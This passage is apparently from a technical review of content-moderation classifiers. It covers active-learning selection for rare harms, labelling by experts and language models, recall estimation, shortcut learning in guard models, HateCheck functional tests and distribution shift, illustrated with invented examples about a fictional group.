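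s(*x*) = sum of e^(−distance from *x* to *z* ÷ δ) over all labelled texts *z*

where δ, set to 10 in the experiments, controls how quickly the influence of a labelled text fades. A text at distances 2 and 5 from the only two labelled texts gets e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.5) = 1.43. One at distances 30 and 40 gets 0.07, so HAL explores that one first.

In a test on artificial data, 0.5% of the points were positive, and these lay in 10 of 300 clusters. HAL needed fewer than 2,000 labels to match the performance that boundary sampling alone reached with 14,000. The advantage shrank as the classes became more balanced and disappeared when they were equal in size. On images of handwritten digits, with 1.5% positives, HAL was clearly better at around 3,000 labels but only marginally better with more labels.

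Neither dataset contained text, and the artificial one had the kind of hidden clusters that HAL is good at finding. Kazerouni and colleagues also chose the best value of *p* after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that a developer may not be able to do this in practice. In real traffic, the texts that differ most from the labelled ones might often be harmless, such as computer code or text in an unusual language.

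AnchorAL searches around known examples instead. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, describe each round as follows:

1. Choose ten labelled texts from each class, called anchors, that differ as much as possible from each other.
2. For each anchor, retrieve the 50 most similar unlabelled texts.
3. Run any active-learning method on these texts alone, at most 1,000 of them when there are two classes.
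4. Label the 25 texts it selects, retrain, and choose new anchors.

Because the anchors change, each round covers a different part of the data. The search is also fast because the classifier scores only the retrieved texts. Lesci and Vlachos compared AnchorAL with taking a random subset of 10,000 texts each round, and with SEALS, an earlier method that keeps the neighbours of every text labelled so far. One dataset was WikiToxic, a collection of comments reduced so that 1% were toxic. Another was a set of Amazon products, 0.09% of them in agriculture. Performance below is the area under the curve of rare-class F1 against the number of labels, measured for all three methods at the same number of labels.

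| Dataset | Method | Minutes spent selecting | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiToxic, 1% | AnchorAL | 2.6 | 99.0 |
| | SEALS | 60.9 | 97.6 |
| | Random subset | 20.4 | 94.6 |
| Amazon, 0.09% | AnchorAL | 4.4 | 64.9 |
| | SEALS | 85.4 | 63.7 |
| | Random subset | 29.0 | 54.3 |

AnchorAL mainly saves time compared with SEALS. It also finds more examples of the rare class than random subsets do, especially when that class is rarest. Ordinary active learning over the full Amazon pool produced only 475 labels in six hours.

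AnchorAL needs examples to use as anchors, and each run began with five from every rare class. If a class makes up 0.09% of texts, a person reading at random would need to read about 5,600 to find five examples, or about 29,000 for hateful threats at OpenAI's 2022 rate. A moderation team could use generated examples instead. It could also choose anchors separately for each harm category, although Lesci and Vlachos tested only tasks in which every text has one label.

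### Expert labels and labels from language models

Labelling only a small, selected set of examples makes better annotators affordable. In the title of a post published on August 7, 2025, Google Research claimed a 10,000-fold reduction in training data. According to the summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds for examples near the decision boundary. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts then rose by 55–65%.

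Those numbers amount to a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000 is an upper figure for production systems. The comparison also changed both the choice of texts and the people who labelled them, so part of the gain could come from training a model on expert labels before testing it against expert labels.

Other developers have language models do the labelling, often because of cost and the rarity of harmful texts. Kumar and colleagues cite both reasons in their work on offensive advertisements. In *Next Generation Active Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped using human labellers after the first 50 labels. Their classifier selects texts as usual, five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each propose labels, and another model combines the proposals into one label. To protect against bad labels, the training procedure gives less weight to a text if the combined label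 contradicts the classifier's prediction, and it penalises the classifier for choosing any class that all five models rate as unlikely.

On news, film reviews, questions and medical abstracts, the system performed about as well as one with human labels. For rare harms, both protections could backfire. When the language models correctly spot a veiled threat that the classifier missed, their disagreement with the classifier reduces the weight given to the most useful text in the batch. If all five models miss the threat, the penalty pushes the classifier further towards missing it. Fifty starting labels would also be unlikely to include any example of a rare harm, unless someone chose them deliberately.

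*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different way to select texts for a language model to label. The algorithm processes each text once, in random order, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the smaller model's uncertainty, so it never has to search the entire pool for the most uncertain text. In tests at the US Federal Reserve Board, the method needed up to 80% fewer labels than random selection.

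The method would work less well for extremely rare harms. Suppose a million texts score 0.01 for a harm and 100 texts score 0.5, and uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the likelier answer. Each text in the first group has an uncertainty of 0.01 and each in the second has 0.5, so the algorithm would accept 200 texts that the model is confident are harmless for every uncertain one. A moderation team would probably have to filter the pool first.

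### Harms that never get selected

The most serious objection to active learning is that it depends on the model it is supposed to correct. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, point out that a model can become "confidently wrong" about some texts and never select them for labeling. The veiled threat against the bakery, which scored 0.03, is an example.

Random selection gives every text a chance, and a developer who records those chances can estimate how much the model misses. Suppose a team scores 500,000 texts. It labels all 1,000 that score above 0.5 and finds that 400 are harmful. It also labels 1,000 of the other 499,000 at random and finds two harmful ones. Among the labelled texts, the classifier appears to catch 400 of 402, or 99.5%. But each randomly chosen text stands for 499 others like it, counting itself:

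- harmful texts above the threshold: 400
- estimated harmful texts below it: 2 × 499 = 998
- estimated recall: 400 ÷ 1,398 = 29%

Dividing by a text's chance of selection in this way is called inverse-probability weighting. It works only if every text has some chance of being selected, so a strategy that always takes the scores closest to 0.5 can't be corrected afterwards. Hassan and Alikhani mention similar corrective weights from Farquhar and colleagues (2021) for use during training.

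The estimate is rough because it depends on two texts. Finding two is compatible with about 120 to 3,600 missed harms, and therefore with a recall between 10% and 77%. Even if a random sample of *n* texts contains no examples of a harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 texts that is 0.15%, five times the rate of hateful threats in OpenAI's random sample.

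Grouping similar texts can direct the search to where the model is weak. Hassan and Alikhani's algorithm, D-CALM, sorts the unlabelled texts into clusters and uses labelled development data to measure the model's error rate in each. It then divides the next batch of labels among the clusters in proportion to their error rates. If three clusters have error rates of 5%, 20% and 25%, a batch of 50 labels splits into 5, 20 and 25. With a pretrained model, D-CALM scored higher than plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons across eight text datasets. On a dataset that sorts hate speech by its target, it also selected a more even mix of target groups than plain uncertainty sampling, which concentrated on a few.

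This help requires labels beyond those used for training. The runs used only 100 to 300 training labels, but the development set for the hate-speech targets had 500. For a rare harm, the classifier would also look accurate in nearly every cluster, because nearly every text is harmless. Hassan and Alikhani suggest using the false-negative rate instead where missing harmful text matters most, but measuring that rate requires harmful examples in each cluster.

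Candidates can also come from outside the model. For *ALTO*, a dataset of gender-based online abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) set up tiplines where people could forward messages, and added posts found with keywords from local organisations. The first batch for annotation contained texts that differed from each other. Later batches combined diversity with the model's uncertainty, first about a yes-or-no label and then about several labels. About 42% of the texts used in their experiments were abusive, compared with 7% in existing datasets. The tiplines and keywords must account for part of this difference, but nobody can tell how much without a randomly chosen comparison batch. Some categories remained tiny, with only 12 threats or incitements in the Swahili data.

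### What selection does to scores

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the texts that score 0.3 are harmful. Training on selected texts can disturb calibration in ways that depend on how the developer selected them.

OpenAI's streams choose texts by their scores, before anyone knows the labels. This doesn't change the correct label for any particular text, so annotators would judge "teach them a lesson" the same way whichever stream it came from. A model that could fit every kind of text perfectly would stay calibrated, but real models fit the kinds of text that are most common in their training data better than the rest.

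Choosing by label has a more direct effect. A developer who adds generated threats, or discards harmless texts, raises the share of harmful texts from the true base rate *b* to some higher share *q*. If the harmful texts are otherwise typical, and the harmless ones too, the correction is

true odds = model's odds × [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose this raises hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67% of the training data. A score of 0.5 then means a true probability of only about 4%. The correction doesn't change which text ranks above which, so AUPRC stays the same, but the threshold has to move.

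Selected texts also make a misleading test set. Zhang and colleagues tested their French model on ALTO and on older datasets. From their figures, one can calculate how often it flagged harmless texts:

| | ALTO | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abusive texts | 44% | 3% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 28% | 3% |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The harmless texts in ALTO were much harder to classify, since many discuss women or use gendered slang without being abusive. Yet precision was higher there because abuse was so common. A developer who used ALTO alone would overestimate both the false-positive rate and the precision to expect elsewhere. But the older datasets contributed only 26 abusive French texts to the test, and the model had trained on other texts from the same datasets, which probably made their texts easier to classify.

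### Random validation data

A developer can avoid these distortions by testing on a random sample of traffic kept out of training. But harmful texts are rare, so most of the labels in such a sample go to harmless ones. Kazerouni and colleagues describe the resulting cost of building a test set as an open problem.

OpenAI's own validation set had about 5,500 texts from production, but Markov and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. A random sample would contain only one or two hateful threats, too few to measure how well the model detects them. If they instead included extra harmful texts, the AUPRC figures don't describe the model's performance on ordinary traffic.

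Measuring precision and recall separately requires less labelling. To estimate precision, people only need to label a random sample of the flagged texts. To estimate recall, they also have to search the unflagged texts, but they can sample more heavily from those with moderate scores and correct for this with inverse-probability weights. The texts with the lowest scores will still account for most of the uncertainty, as the two missed harms did in the earlier example. The team should also keep the validation labels out of the training data, which means deciding in advance how much of the labelling budget to spend on measurement.

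### Whether strong pretrained models still benefit

Pretrained models learn a task from few examples, so choosing those examples carefully may matter less. Kirk and colleagues found some support for this. Active learning improved on random selection more for a simple classifier without pretraining than for DistilRoBERTa, which did well even with a few randomly chosen examples. Retraining a language model after every batch also uses a lot of computing power.

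But in their pools, 100 random texts contained at least five abusive ones on average. At the rate of hateful threats in OpenAI's prompts, 100 random texts would have less than a 2% chance of containing any, and even a model that learns quickly can't learn a platform's rule about threats from a sample with no examples of them.

Pretraining may make active learning more effective. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues studied training data that fits more than one rule. If every red object is a square and every blue one a circle, for instance, a model could learn to sort by either colour or shape. A labelled blue square would show which rule is intended, and pretrained models were better at picking out such cases, needing up to five times fewer labels. In moderation, a harmless sentence that mentions a nationality could serve the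 same purpose as the blue square.

The objection is stronger for policy-reading models, which need no training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on ALTO and compared them with much smaller models trained on their own data. In Swahili, the trained single-language model found 78% of the abusive texts, while the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard found 39%. The trained model had lower precision (0.60 against 0.76) but a higher F1 (0.68 against 0.52). In Arabic and French, the trained models also had a higher F1 than either version of gpt-oss-safeguard. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the same number of randomly chosen texts, so the gain shows the value of local labels but not whether active learning was the best way to choose them.

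## Experiments on overfitting to words and templates

A classifier can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled texts. If most training texts that contain a certain word are harmful, the model can lower its training loss by flagging the word, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Such a superficial feature is called a shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts by changing or deleting words and checking how the score changes.

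### How a phrase becomes a shortcut

OpenAI's training data in 2022 included 21 texts with the phrase "all immigrants". Of these, 17 were hateful and 4 were safe, including a warning that threatening immigrants leads to jail. The model scored the phrase by itself as hate, and Markov and colleagues suggest the imbalance between hateful and safe examples as a possible cause.

A model that used only the phrase would minimise its loss on these texts by scoring each of them 17 ÷ 21 = 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all 21 and be right about 17. It would have to learn how each sentence uses the phrase, which is harder, to correct just the other four.

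The 21 texts came from *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), a collection of short test sentences written mostly from templates. Of these sentences, 68.8% are hateful. That is not a problem in a test, but when such sentences are used as training data, group names appear mainly in hateful examples.

Classifiers can also overfit to formatting. OpenAI's testers found that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of tweets.

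Developers can search for likely shortcuts before training. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, used a statistic called local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word *w* goes with a label *y*:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) × log(p(*y* given *w*) ÷ p(*y*))

Suppose half of 1,000 training texts are harmful, and a word appears in 21 of the texts, 17 of them harmful. Its LMI for the harmful label is 0.017 × ln(0.81 ÷ 0.5) = 0.0082. A word that appears in only two texts, both harmful, has an LMI of 0.0014, although it predicts the label perfectly. LMI gives more weight to common words, which can also lower the training loss most.

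In the training data of the guard model WildGuard, the five items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of that data is synthetic, and its safe prompts tend to be questions while its harmful ones tend to be commands.

### What ordinary controls can prevent

The usual precautions against overfitting stop a model from memorising individual training texts:

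- **Dropout** sets a random share of a network's intermediate values to zero at each training step, so that the model can't depend on any one of them. OpenAI used a rate of 0.1 in its output heads, which switches off about 26 of the 256 values in a head. Stepanov and Smechov used 0.3 for Opir.
- **Few epochs** means few passes through the training data. OpenAI stopped after at most three. More recently, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also used three, with a dropout rate of 0.05.
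- **Held-out data** shows when a model keeps improving on its training texts but not on new ones. Opir's developers set aside 10% of their data for this.
- **Duplicate removal** keeps copies of a training text out of the held-out data, where the model could classify them from memory.

Templates make duplicates harder to spot. The template "I live with two [group]" produces seven HateCheck sentences, one for each group. If a developer randomly assigns 90% of sentences to the training data and 10% to the held-out data, the chance that a held-out sentence from this template has none of the other six in the training data is about one in a million. The developer should therefore keep all sentences from a template in the same set.

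Even a clean split between training and test data doesn't expose a shortcut that works on both. If 81% of the held-out texts containing "all immigrants" are hateful, a model that flags the phrase will be right on 81% of those texts and seem to have learned something useful. Finding the shortcut requires texts that contain either the phrase or the harm, but not both, or a way to see which words produced the score.

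### Input reduction, step by step

Input reduction takes the second approach. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured a word's importance by how much the model's confidence falls without it:

importance of a word = score of the text − score of the text without that word

OpenAI applied the idea to its training data. In outline, the procedure is:

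1. Score the text, then estimate how much each token, a word or part of a word, contributes to the score.
2. Delete the token that matters least.
3. Repeat until the score falls below 0.8.
4. Inspect the tokens that were still there just before it fell.

With invented scores, a text about the Northlanders might shrink like this:

| Remaining text | Hate score |
|---|---|
| Honestly, all Northlanders cheat at cards | 0.95 |
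| all Northlanders cheat at cards | 0.95 |
| all Northlanders cheat | 0.93 |
| all Northlanders | 0.86 |
| Northlanders | 0.71 |

The last version scoring above 0.8 is "all Northlanders", which contains no accusation, so the model was right to flag the original text but did so for the wrong reason. If "Northlanders cheat" had remained instead, the model would at least have used both the target and the insult.

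The procedure shortened OpenAI's texts from an average of 722.3 characters to 15.9. The team compared the remaining key tokens with the output of other companies' moderation services and with keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. When they read the other 3%, they found full stops that contributed to the score, long leftover passages that suggested the model had memorised the text, and fragments of words that users had misspelled or split with spaces.

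The 97% figure shows that the model mostly relied on words connected with harm, not that it understood how a text used them. A program that flagged every text containing "kill" would leave "kill" as the key token each time, and the word would pass a keyword-list check however the text used it. The other companies' services may share this weakness, in which case their agreement adds little evidence of understanding. The team also ran the procedure on training texts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

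The few words left after a text is reduced may not explain the model's original score. In a reading-comprehension test, Feng and colleagues removed words one at a time from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", starting with "Broncos". Without that word, people could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with the same confidence. Across 200 such questions, people's F1 fell from 81% on the originals to 32% on the reduced versions.

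The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about fragments. When the researchers trained them to be, the average remainder grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. A strange remainder from a moderation classifier could likewise reflect its behaviour on fragments more than its reasons for flagging the full text. Testing the suspected phrase in new, harmless sentences would show whether the phrase itself triggers the flag.

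### Contrastive examples

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can add training texts that contradict it. Markov and colleagues filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object. The first gives a hateful text and the second a safe one. A complete set of contrasts also varies the description:

| Subject | Negative description | Neutral description |
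|---|---|---|
| Group | "Northlanders are narrow-minded": hateful | "Northlanders are early risers": safe |
| Object | "Black blankets are narrow-minded": safe | "Black blankets are warm": safe |

Suppose the model adds points for a group name and for a negative adjective, and flags any text that scores more than 1. It will leave the safe texts in the table unflagged if each feature is worth at most 1 point, and it will flag the hateful text if the two together are worth more than 1. Giving each feature 0.6 points meets both conditions.

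All four cells matter because every text with a group name is hateful in a template that changes only the subject, so training on that template alone would strengthen the shortcut it should remove. The neutral statements about groups must come from other templates or from ordinary training texts. Sentences about narrow-minded blankets are also unlike anything people post, and a model could learn to tell groups from household objects without learning to tell an insult against Northlanders from a complaint about Northlander cheese.

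OpenAI added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones and tested both versions on production traffic. Each AUPRC below is an average over three training runs:

| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 |
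| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | **0.093** |

Seven categories improved, but graphic violence lost almost half its AUPRC. This may be because the new examples contained little graphic violence, which then made up a smaller share of the training data. The validation set may also have had few positive examples of graphic violence, in which case a handful of texts could change the AUPRC considerably.

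Markov and colleagues credit the contrast between subjects for the improvement in hate detection. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because it doesn't include a comparison with 69,000 synthetic examples that lack the contrast. AUPRC also doesn't directly measure identity-term bias, the tendency to flag a text for naming a group. The team reports that the templates reduced this bias but didn't remove it, and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" could still raise the sexual-content score.

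### More data with unchecked labels

A large set of unchecked generated texts made OpenAI's model worse, because the quantity didn't make up for the wrong labels. Some of these texts came from prompts that contained existing examples, and they were labeled harmful if all the examples were harmful. For example, a prompt with three insults against Northlanders might produce an apology to them, which would still enter the training data as hate.

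Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem with human labels in work on offensive advertisements. Repeating the few harmful examples during training, a common remedy for imbalance, often amplified label errors. Deeper models became more confident in their wrong predictions.

Labels from a fine-tuned Gemini model worked better. A small model trained only on such labels more than doubled the baseline's AUPRC, but its design had also changed, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's generated texts took their labels from the prompt, whereas Google's model read each example before labelling it.

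### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability with a set of short texts whose correct labels are clear. Röttger and colleagues chose what HateCheck would test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate. They wrote 18 tests for hateful expressions, such as threats and misspelled insults, and 11 for harmless texts that resemble them. Five annotators labelled each text, and the team then removed unclear texts and others from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

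The harmless cases are close copies of hateful ones. "I hate Northlanders" would become "I love Northlanders", and a model that reacts only to the group name would treat both alike. In 2020 the team tested BERT, a pretrained language model, after training it on hateful tweets. They also tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on the same tests for newer language models that had no special training for the task. The table compares the share of harmless texts that each system classified correctly:

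| Type of harmless text | BERT, 2020 | Perspective, 2020 | Llama 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 21% | 84% | 92% |
| Positive statement about a group | 22% | 54% | 85% |
| Negated hate ("No Northlander deserves to suffer") | 13% | 4% | 63% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 27% | 16% | 6% |
| Condemning hate without a full quotation | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 40% | 28% | 29% |

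Llama 3 rarely mistakes a group name for hate, but it does worse than the older systems when someone quotes hate to oppose it. Mistral and Flan-T5, two other models in the 2025 comparison, also got only 23% and 15% of those quotations right, respectively. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy lists such quotations as harmless, so its annotators would have had to label them differently from most of these models.

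BERT's failures had not been obvious from its macro-F1 of about 0.71 on held-out tweets. The researchers trained a second BERT model on a different collection of tweets and got a different pattern of errors, which suggests that the data was one cause. The first model also recognised only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69–74% for every other group. Identity-term bias can therefore leave one group with too little protection as well as cause false alarms about another.

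Overall accuracy on HateCheck is a poor guide to how well a system works. A program that flagged everything would score 69%, better than either BERT model (63% and 60%). SiftNinja, a commercial system that flagged very little, got 87% of the harmless cases right but only 9% of the hateful ones. Results for individual tests are more useful, as long as developers read the hateful and harmless tests together.

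HateCheck is not a fair test of a model trained on its cases. The training data for OpenAI's 2022 model included at least 21 of them, so a good score could partly reflect memorization.

### Whether newer guard models rely on trigger words

Tasawong and colleagues tested WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard for overfitting to words. They took the 100 words most strongly associated with harm in each model's training data and combined random selections of them into lists. Both models generally flagged more of these meaningless lists as the number of harm-associated words in them grew. Lists of random vocabulary did not have the same effect.

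The opposite test added words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed up to 20 of them, and NemoGuard missed up to 135. Judging by its recall on the same benchmark, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 without the added words. Both models use individual words as evidence, but tests with meaningless word lists don't measure how often this causes errors in ordinary sentences.

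To reduce the effect, the researchers shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original one:

corrected score = score of the prompt − α × λ × score of the shuffled prompt

where λ depends on the share of trigger words in the prompt and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for harmful words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe words did the reverse. A word such as "kill" is real evidence of violence, even if weak evidence, and a model that ignores it will miss some threats.

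Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table shows six of them, with their average F1 on six other benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe texts:

| Guard model | Harmless prompts passed | Average F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0% | 0.36 |
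| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8% | 0.78 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.9% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.0% | 0.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.9% | 0.70 |

ShieldGemma's near-perfect pass rate says little about its understanding, since it also misses many harmful texts at the same threshold. LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, has a better balance. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

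score = log p(text, given unsafe) − log p(text, given safe)

Every word the model has to predict contributes to this score, so a single phrase should have less influence. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the scores from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to near certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. A jump isn't always a mistake, because one phrase can make a text harmful. An example about credit card details is stronger evidence of a problem, because moving the phrase to another place in the prompt could reverse a guard's decision.

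Some newer guards handle individual trigger words well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, which reasons about a prompt before classifying it. On XSTest, a benchmark with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, it wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts and reached an F1 of 95.6%. The tested version is called Arbiter-wildguardmix, after WildGuard's training data. The share of words associated with safety is similar in XSTest's harmless prompts (29%) and in that data (33%), which may have made those prompts easier to classify. But the share is even higher in XSTest's harmful prompts (36%), so the high F1 can't come from treating those words as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

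Good results on one benchmark don't always carry over to another. Opir's largest model was trained on harmless texts about sensitive subjects and scored 94% when it categorised XSTest, but only 33% on the hardest part of OR-Bench. *GLiGuard* scored 54% on that part, but still wrongly flagged figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". Its developers argue that a notable portion of its apparent false alarms result from debatable benchmark labels. They may be right, but they made that judgement after seeing their own model's answers, and the judgement of independent annotators would be more convincing.

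More varied training data can help. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) linked another shortcut to unbalanced labels and found it much weaker in guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses.

Probes that read a language model's internal activity can have the same problem. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC, the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed telltale words. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were usually ranking harmful texts below harmless ones. In a pilot study, training on pairs of texts with the same vocabulary but different intentions substantially improved robustness.

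### Shortcuts that affect several categories

A shortcut that the model learns for one category could also raise its scores for others, because the output heads share a core. OpenAI's testers saw something like this in 2022, when words that can refer to race, such as "black", raised the scores for both hate and violence. They expected the model to rate a statement of dislike for black cats as harmless.

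More recent evidence comes from *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which tested moderation models on texts in which members of a group reclaim a slur used against them. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, for all three slurs in the study. OpenAI's current moderation model often gave these texts raised scores for harassment as well as hate. Llama Guard also applied its violent crimes label, though in fewer than ten cases.

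These results show that one word can be associated with high scores in several categories, but they don't show why. The hate examples may have influenced the other heads through the shared core, or the word may have been common in the training texts for each category separately. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could train two versions of a classifier on data that differ only in how many hateful texts mention Northlanders, then compare their violence scores for "Northlanders bake good bread". That comparison isn't possible with tests of finished models, and many tests of guard models record only whether a text is safe or unsafe.

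Such a test needs careful scoring when there are several categories. HateCheck counts "You make me sick", said to one person, as not hateful because it doesn't attack a protected group, but OpenAI's taxonomy could still class it as harassment. If the tester counts any flag as hate, a system that follows its own rules and flags the sentence as harassment will be marked wrong on HateCheck. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) sets a useful precedent by recording both the overall verdict and the hate label for Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service.

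### What template tests leave unmeasured

HateCheck's sentences average 48 characters, compared with 722 for the OpenAI training texts that went through input reduction. A model might handle a negation correctly in a seven-word sentence but miss it in a long story. The tests also leave out any surrounding conversation, although an earlier message can turn "See you on Friday" into a threat. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful, so the tests omit some of the borderline cases that moderators find hardest.

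Translation removes other test cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A fixed set of sentences also can't include insults that people invent later.

Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The pass rate also doesn't estimate accuracy on real traffic, because the designers decide how many sentences each test contains. If a classifier misclassifies every quotation of hate, the effect on a platform depends on how often its users quote hate, which templates can't measure.

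HateCheck also separates different expressions of hate as far as possible, so that each failure has a clear cause. It therefore has few sentences that combine an insult with a threat, such as "Northlanders are all thieves, and you, Sam, had better watch your back". A classifier could pass separate tests for insults and threats and still return only one label when a sentence contains both.

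## Experiments on varied data

Template tests change one thing at a time, but moving a classifier from its training data to a new source changes many things at once. The new texts may be longer, in another style or language, or about other topics, and their annotators may have followed different definitions. Such differences are called distribution shift.

Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own production traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the production texts were usually much longer and contained few-shot prompts, in which a user gives a language model several examples before the actual request. An insult the length of a tweet may be only a small part of such a prompt.

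How well a model detects harmful text also depends on the mix of topics in its training and test data. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that tests on academic datasets greatly overstate how well hate-speech models work, and that the models fail on data with a different mix of target groups, such as one day's posts on Twitter. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports that training on general hate speech helps a model detect misogyny, but only up to a point.

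Variation in style can be even harder to handle. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes evidence that language models separate explicit hate from harmless text but group implicit hate with the harmless text. A model trained on explicit statements such as "Northlanders are thieves" may therefore miss implicit ones such as "Count your spoons after a Northlander visits."

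### Different texts or different labels

The joint probability of a text *x* and a label *y* has two parts:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y* given *x*)

If only p(*x*) changes, the platform receives different texts but would label any given text as before. The training labels are still right, and the only problem is that the model has trained on too few texts of the new kind. If p(*y* given *x*) changes, some texts get different labels. When two rulebooks disagree about 10% of texts, a model that has learned one perfectly is wrong on 10% of texts under the other, and more training on the old labels can't fix this.

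When a classifier is less accurate on new data, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cause is the text, the definition of the category or the labels. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested GPT-4, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on reader comments from German online newspapers. The comments differed from English tweets in language and style, and the dataset defined hate speech differently from the two moderation services. Some of the test labels were also wrong by the dataset's own rules, and the researchers changed 201 labels when they re-annotated the 1,592 test comments.

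*xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer between datasets both to models that learned quirks of one dataset and to differences in labelling criteria. To separate the two causes, a developer can have people label a sample from the new source twice, once under each set of criteria. The disagreement between the two sets of labels measures how much the meaning of the labels has changed. The model's errors against the labels made under its original criteria measure its difficulty with the new texts.

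### OpenAI's classifier against Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their 2022 model with Perspective on five sources of data. The table gives the AUPRC for each. The last column names the system whose scores the researchers marked as only approximately matching the category. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the base rates differ between rows.

| Test data | Category | Perspective | OpenAI | Approximate match |
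|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set | Sexual content | 0.871 | **0.970** | Perspective |
| | Hate | 0.691 | **0.797** | |
| | Violence | 0.520 | **0.737** | |
| | Harassment | 0.390 | **0.619** | Perspective |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | **0.977** | 0.930 | OpenAI |
| | Obscene | **0.950** | 0.835 | OpenAI |
| | Threat | **0.749** | 0.614 | OpenAI |
| | Insult | **0.881** | 0.855 | |
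| | Identity hate | 0.664 | **0.689** | |
| TweetEval tweets | Hate | 0.596 | **0.647** | |
| | Offensive | **0.792** | 0.702 | Both |
| Stormfront forum | Hate | 0.875 | **0.905** | |
| Reddit posts | Sexual content | 0.896 | **0.942** | Both |

OpenAI's model did better than Perspective in every comparable category of OpenAI's test set, but Perspective did better in four of the five categories labelled under Jigsaw's scheme. Markov and colleagues take this as evidence that the taxonomy of the training data should match the intended use.

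The approximate matches explain part of the pattern. Perspective had no category for sexual content as OpenAI defines it, so the researchers used the highest of its scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation. Under that rule, a comment that merely swears would count as sexual. For Jigsaw's "toxic" label, they used OpenAI's harassment score, although toxic comments include rude remarks that harass nobody. Their results don't mark the violence comparison as approximate, but they acknowledge elsewhere that Perspective's "threat" score leaves out graphic violence.

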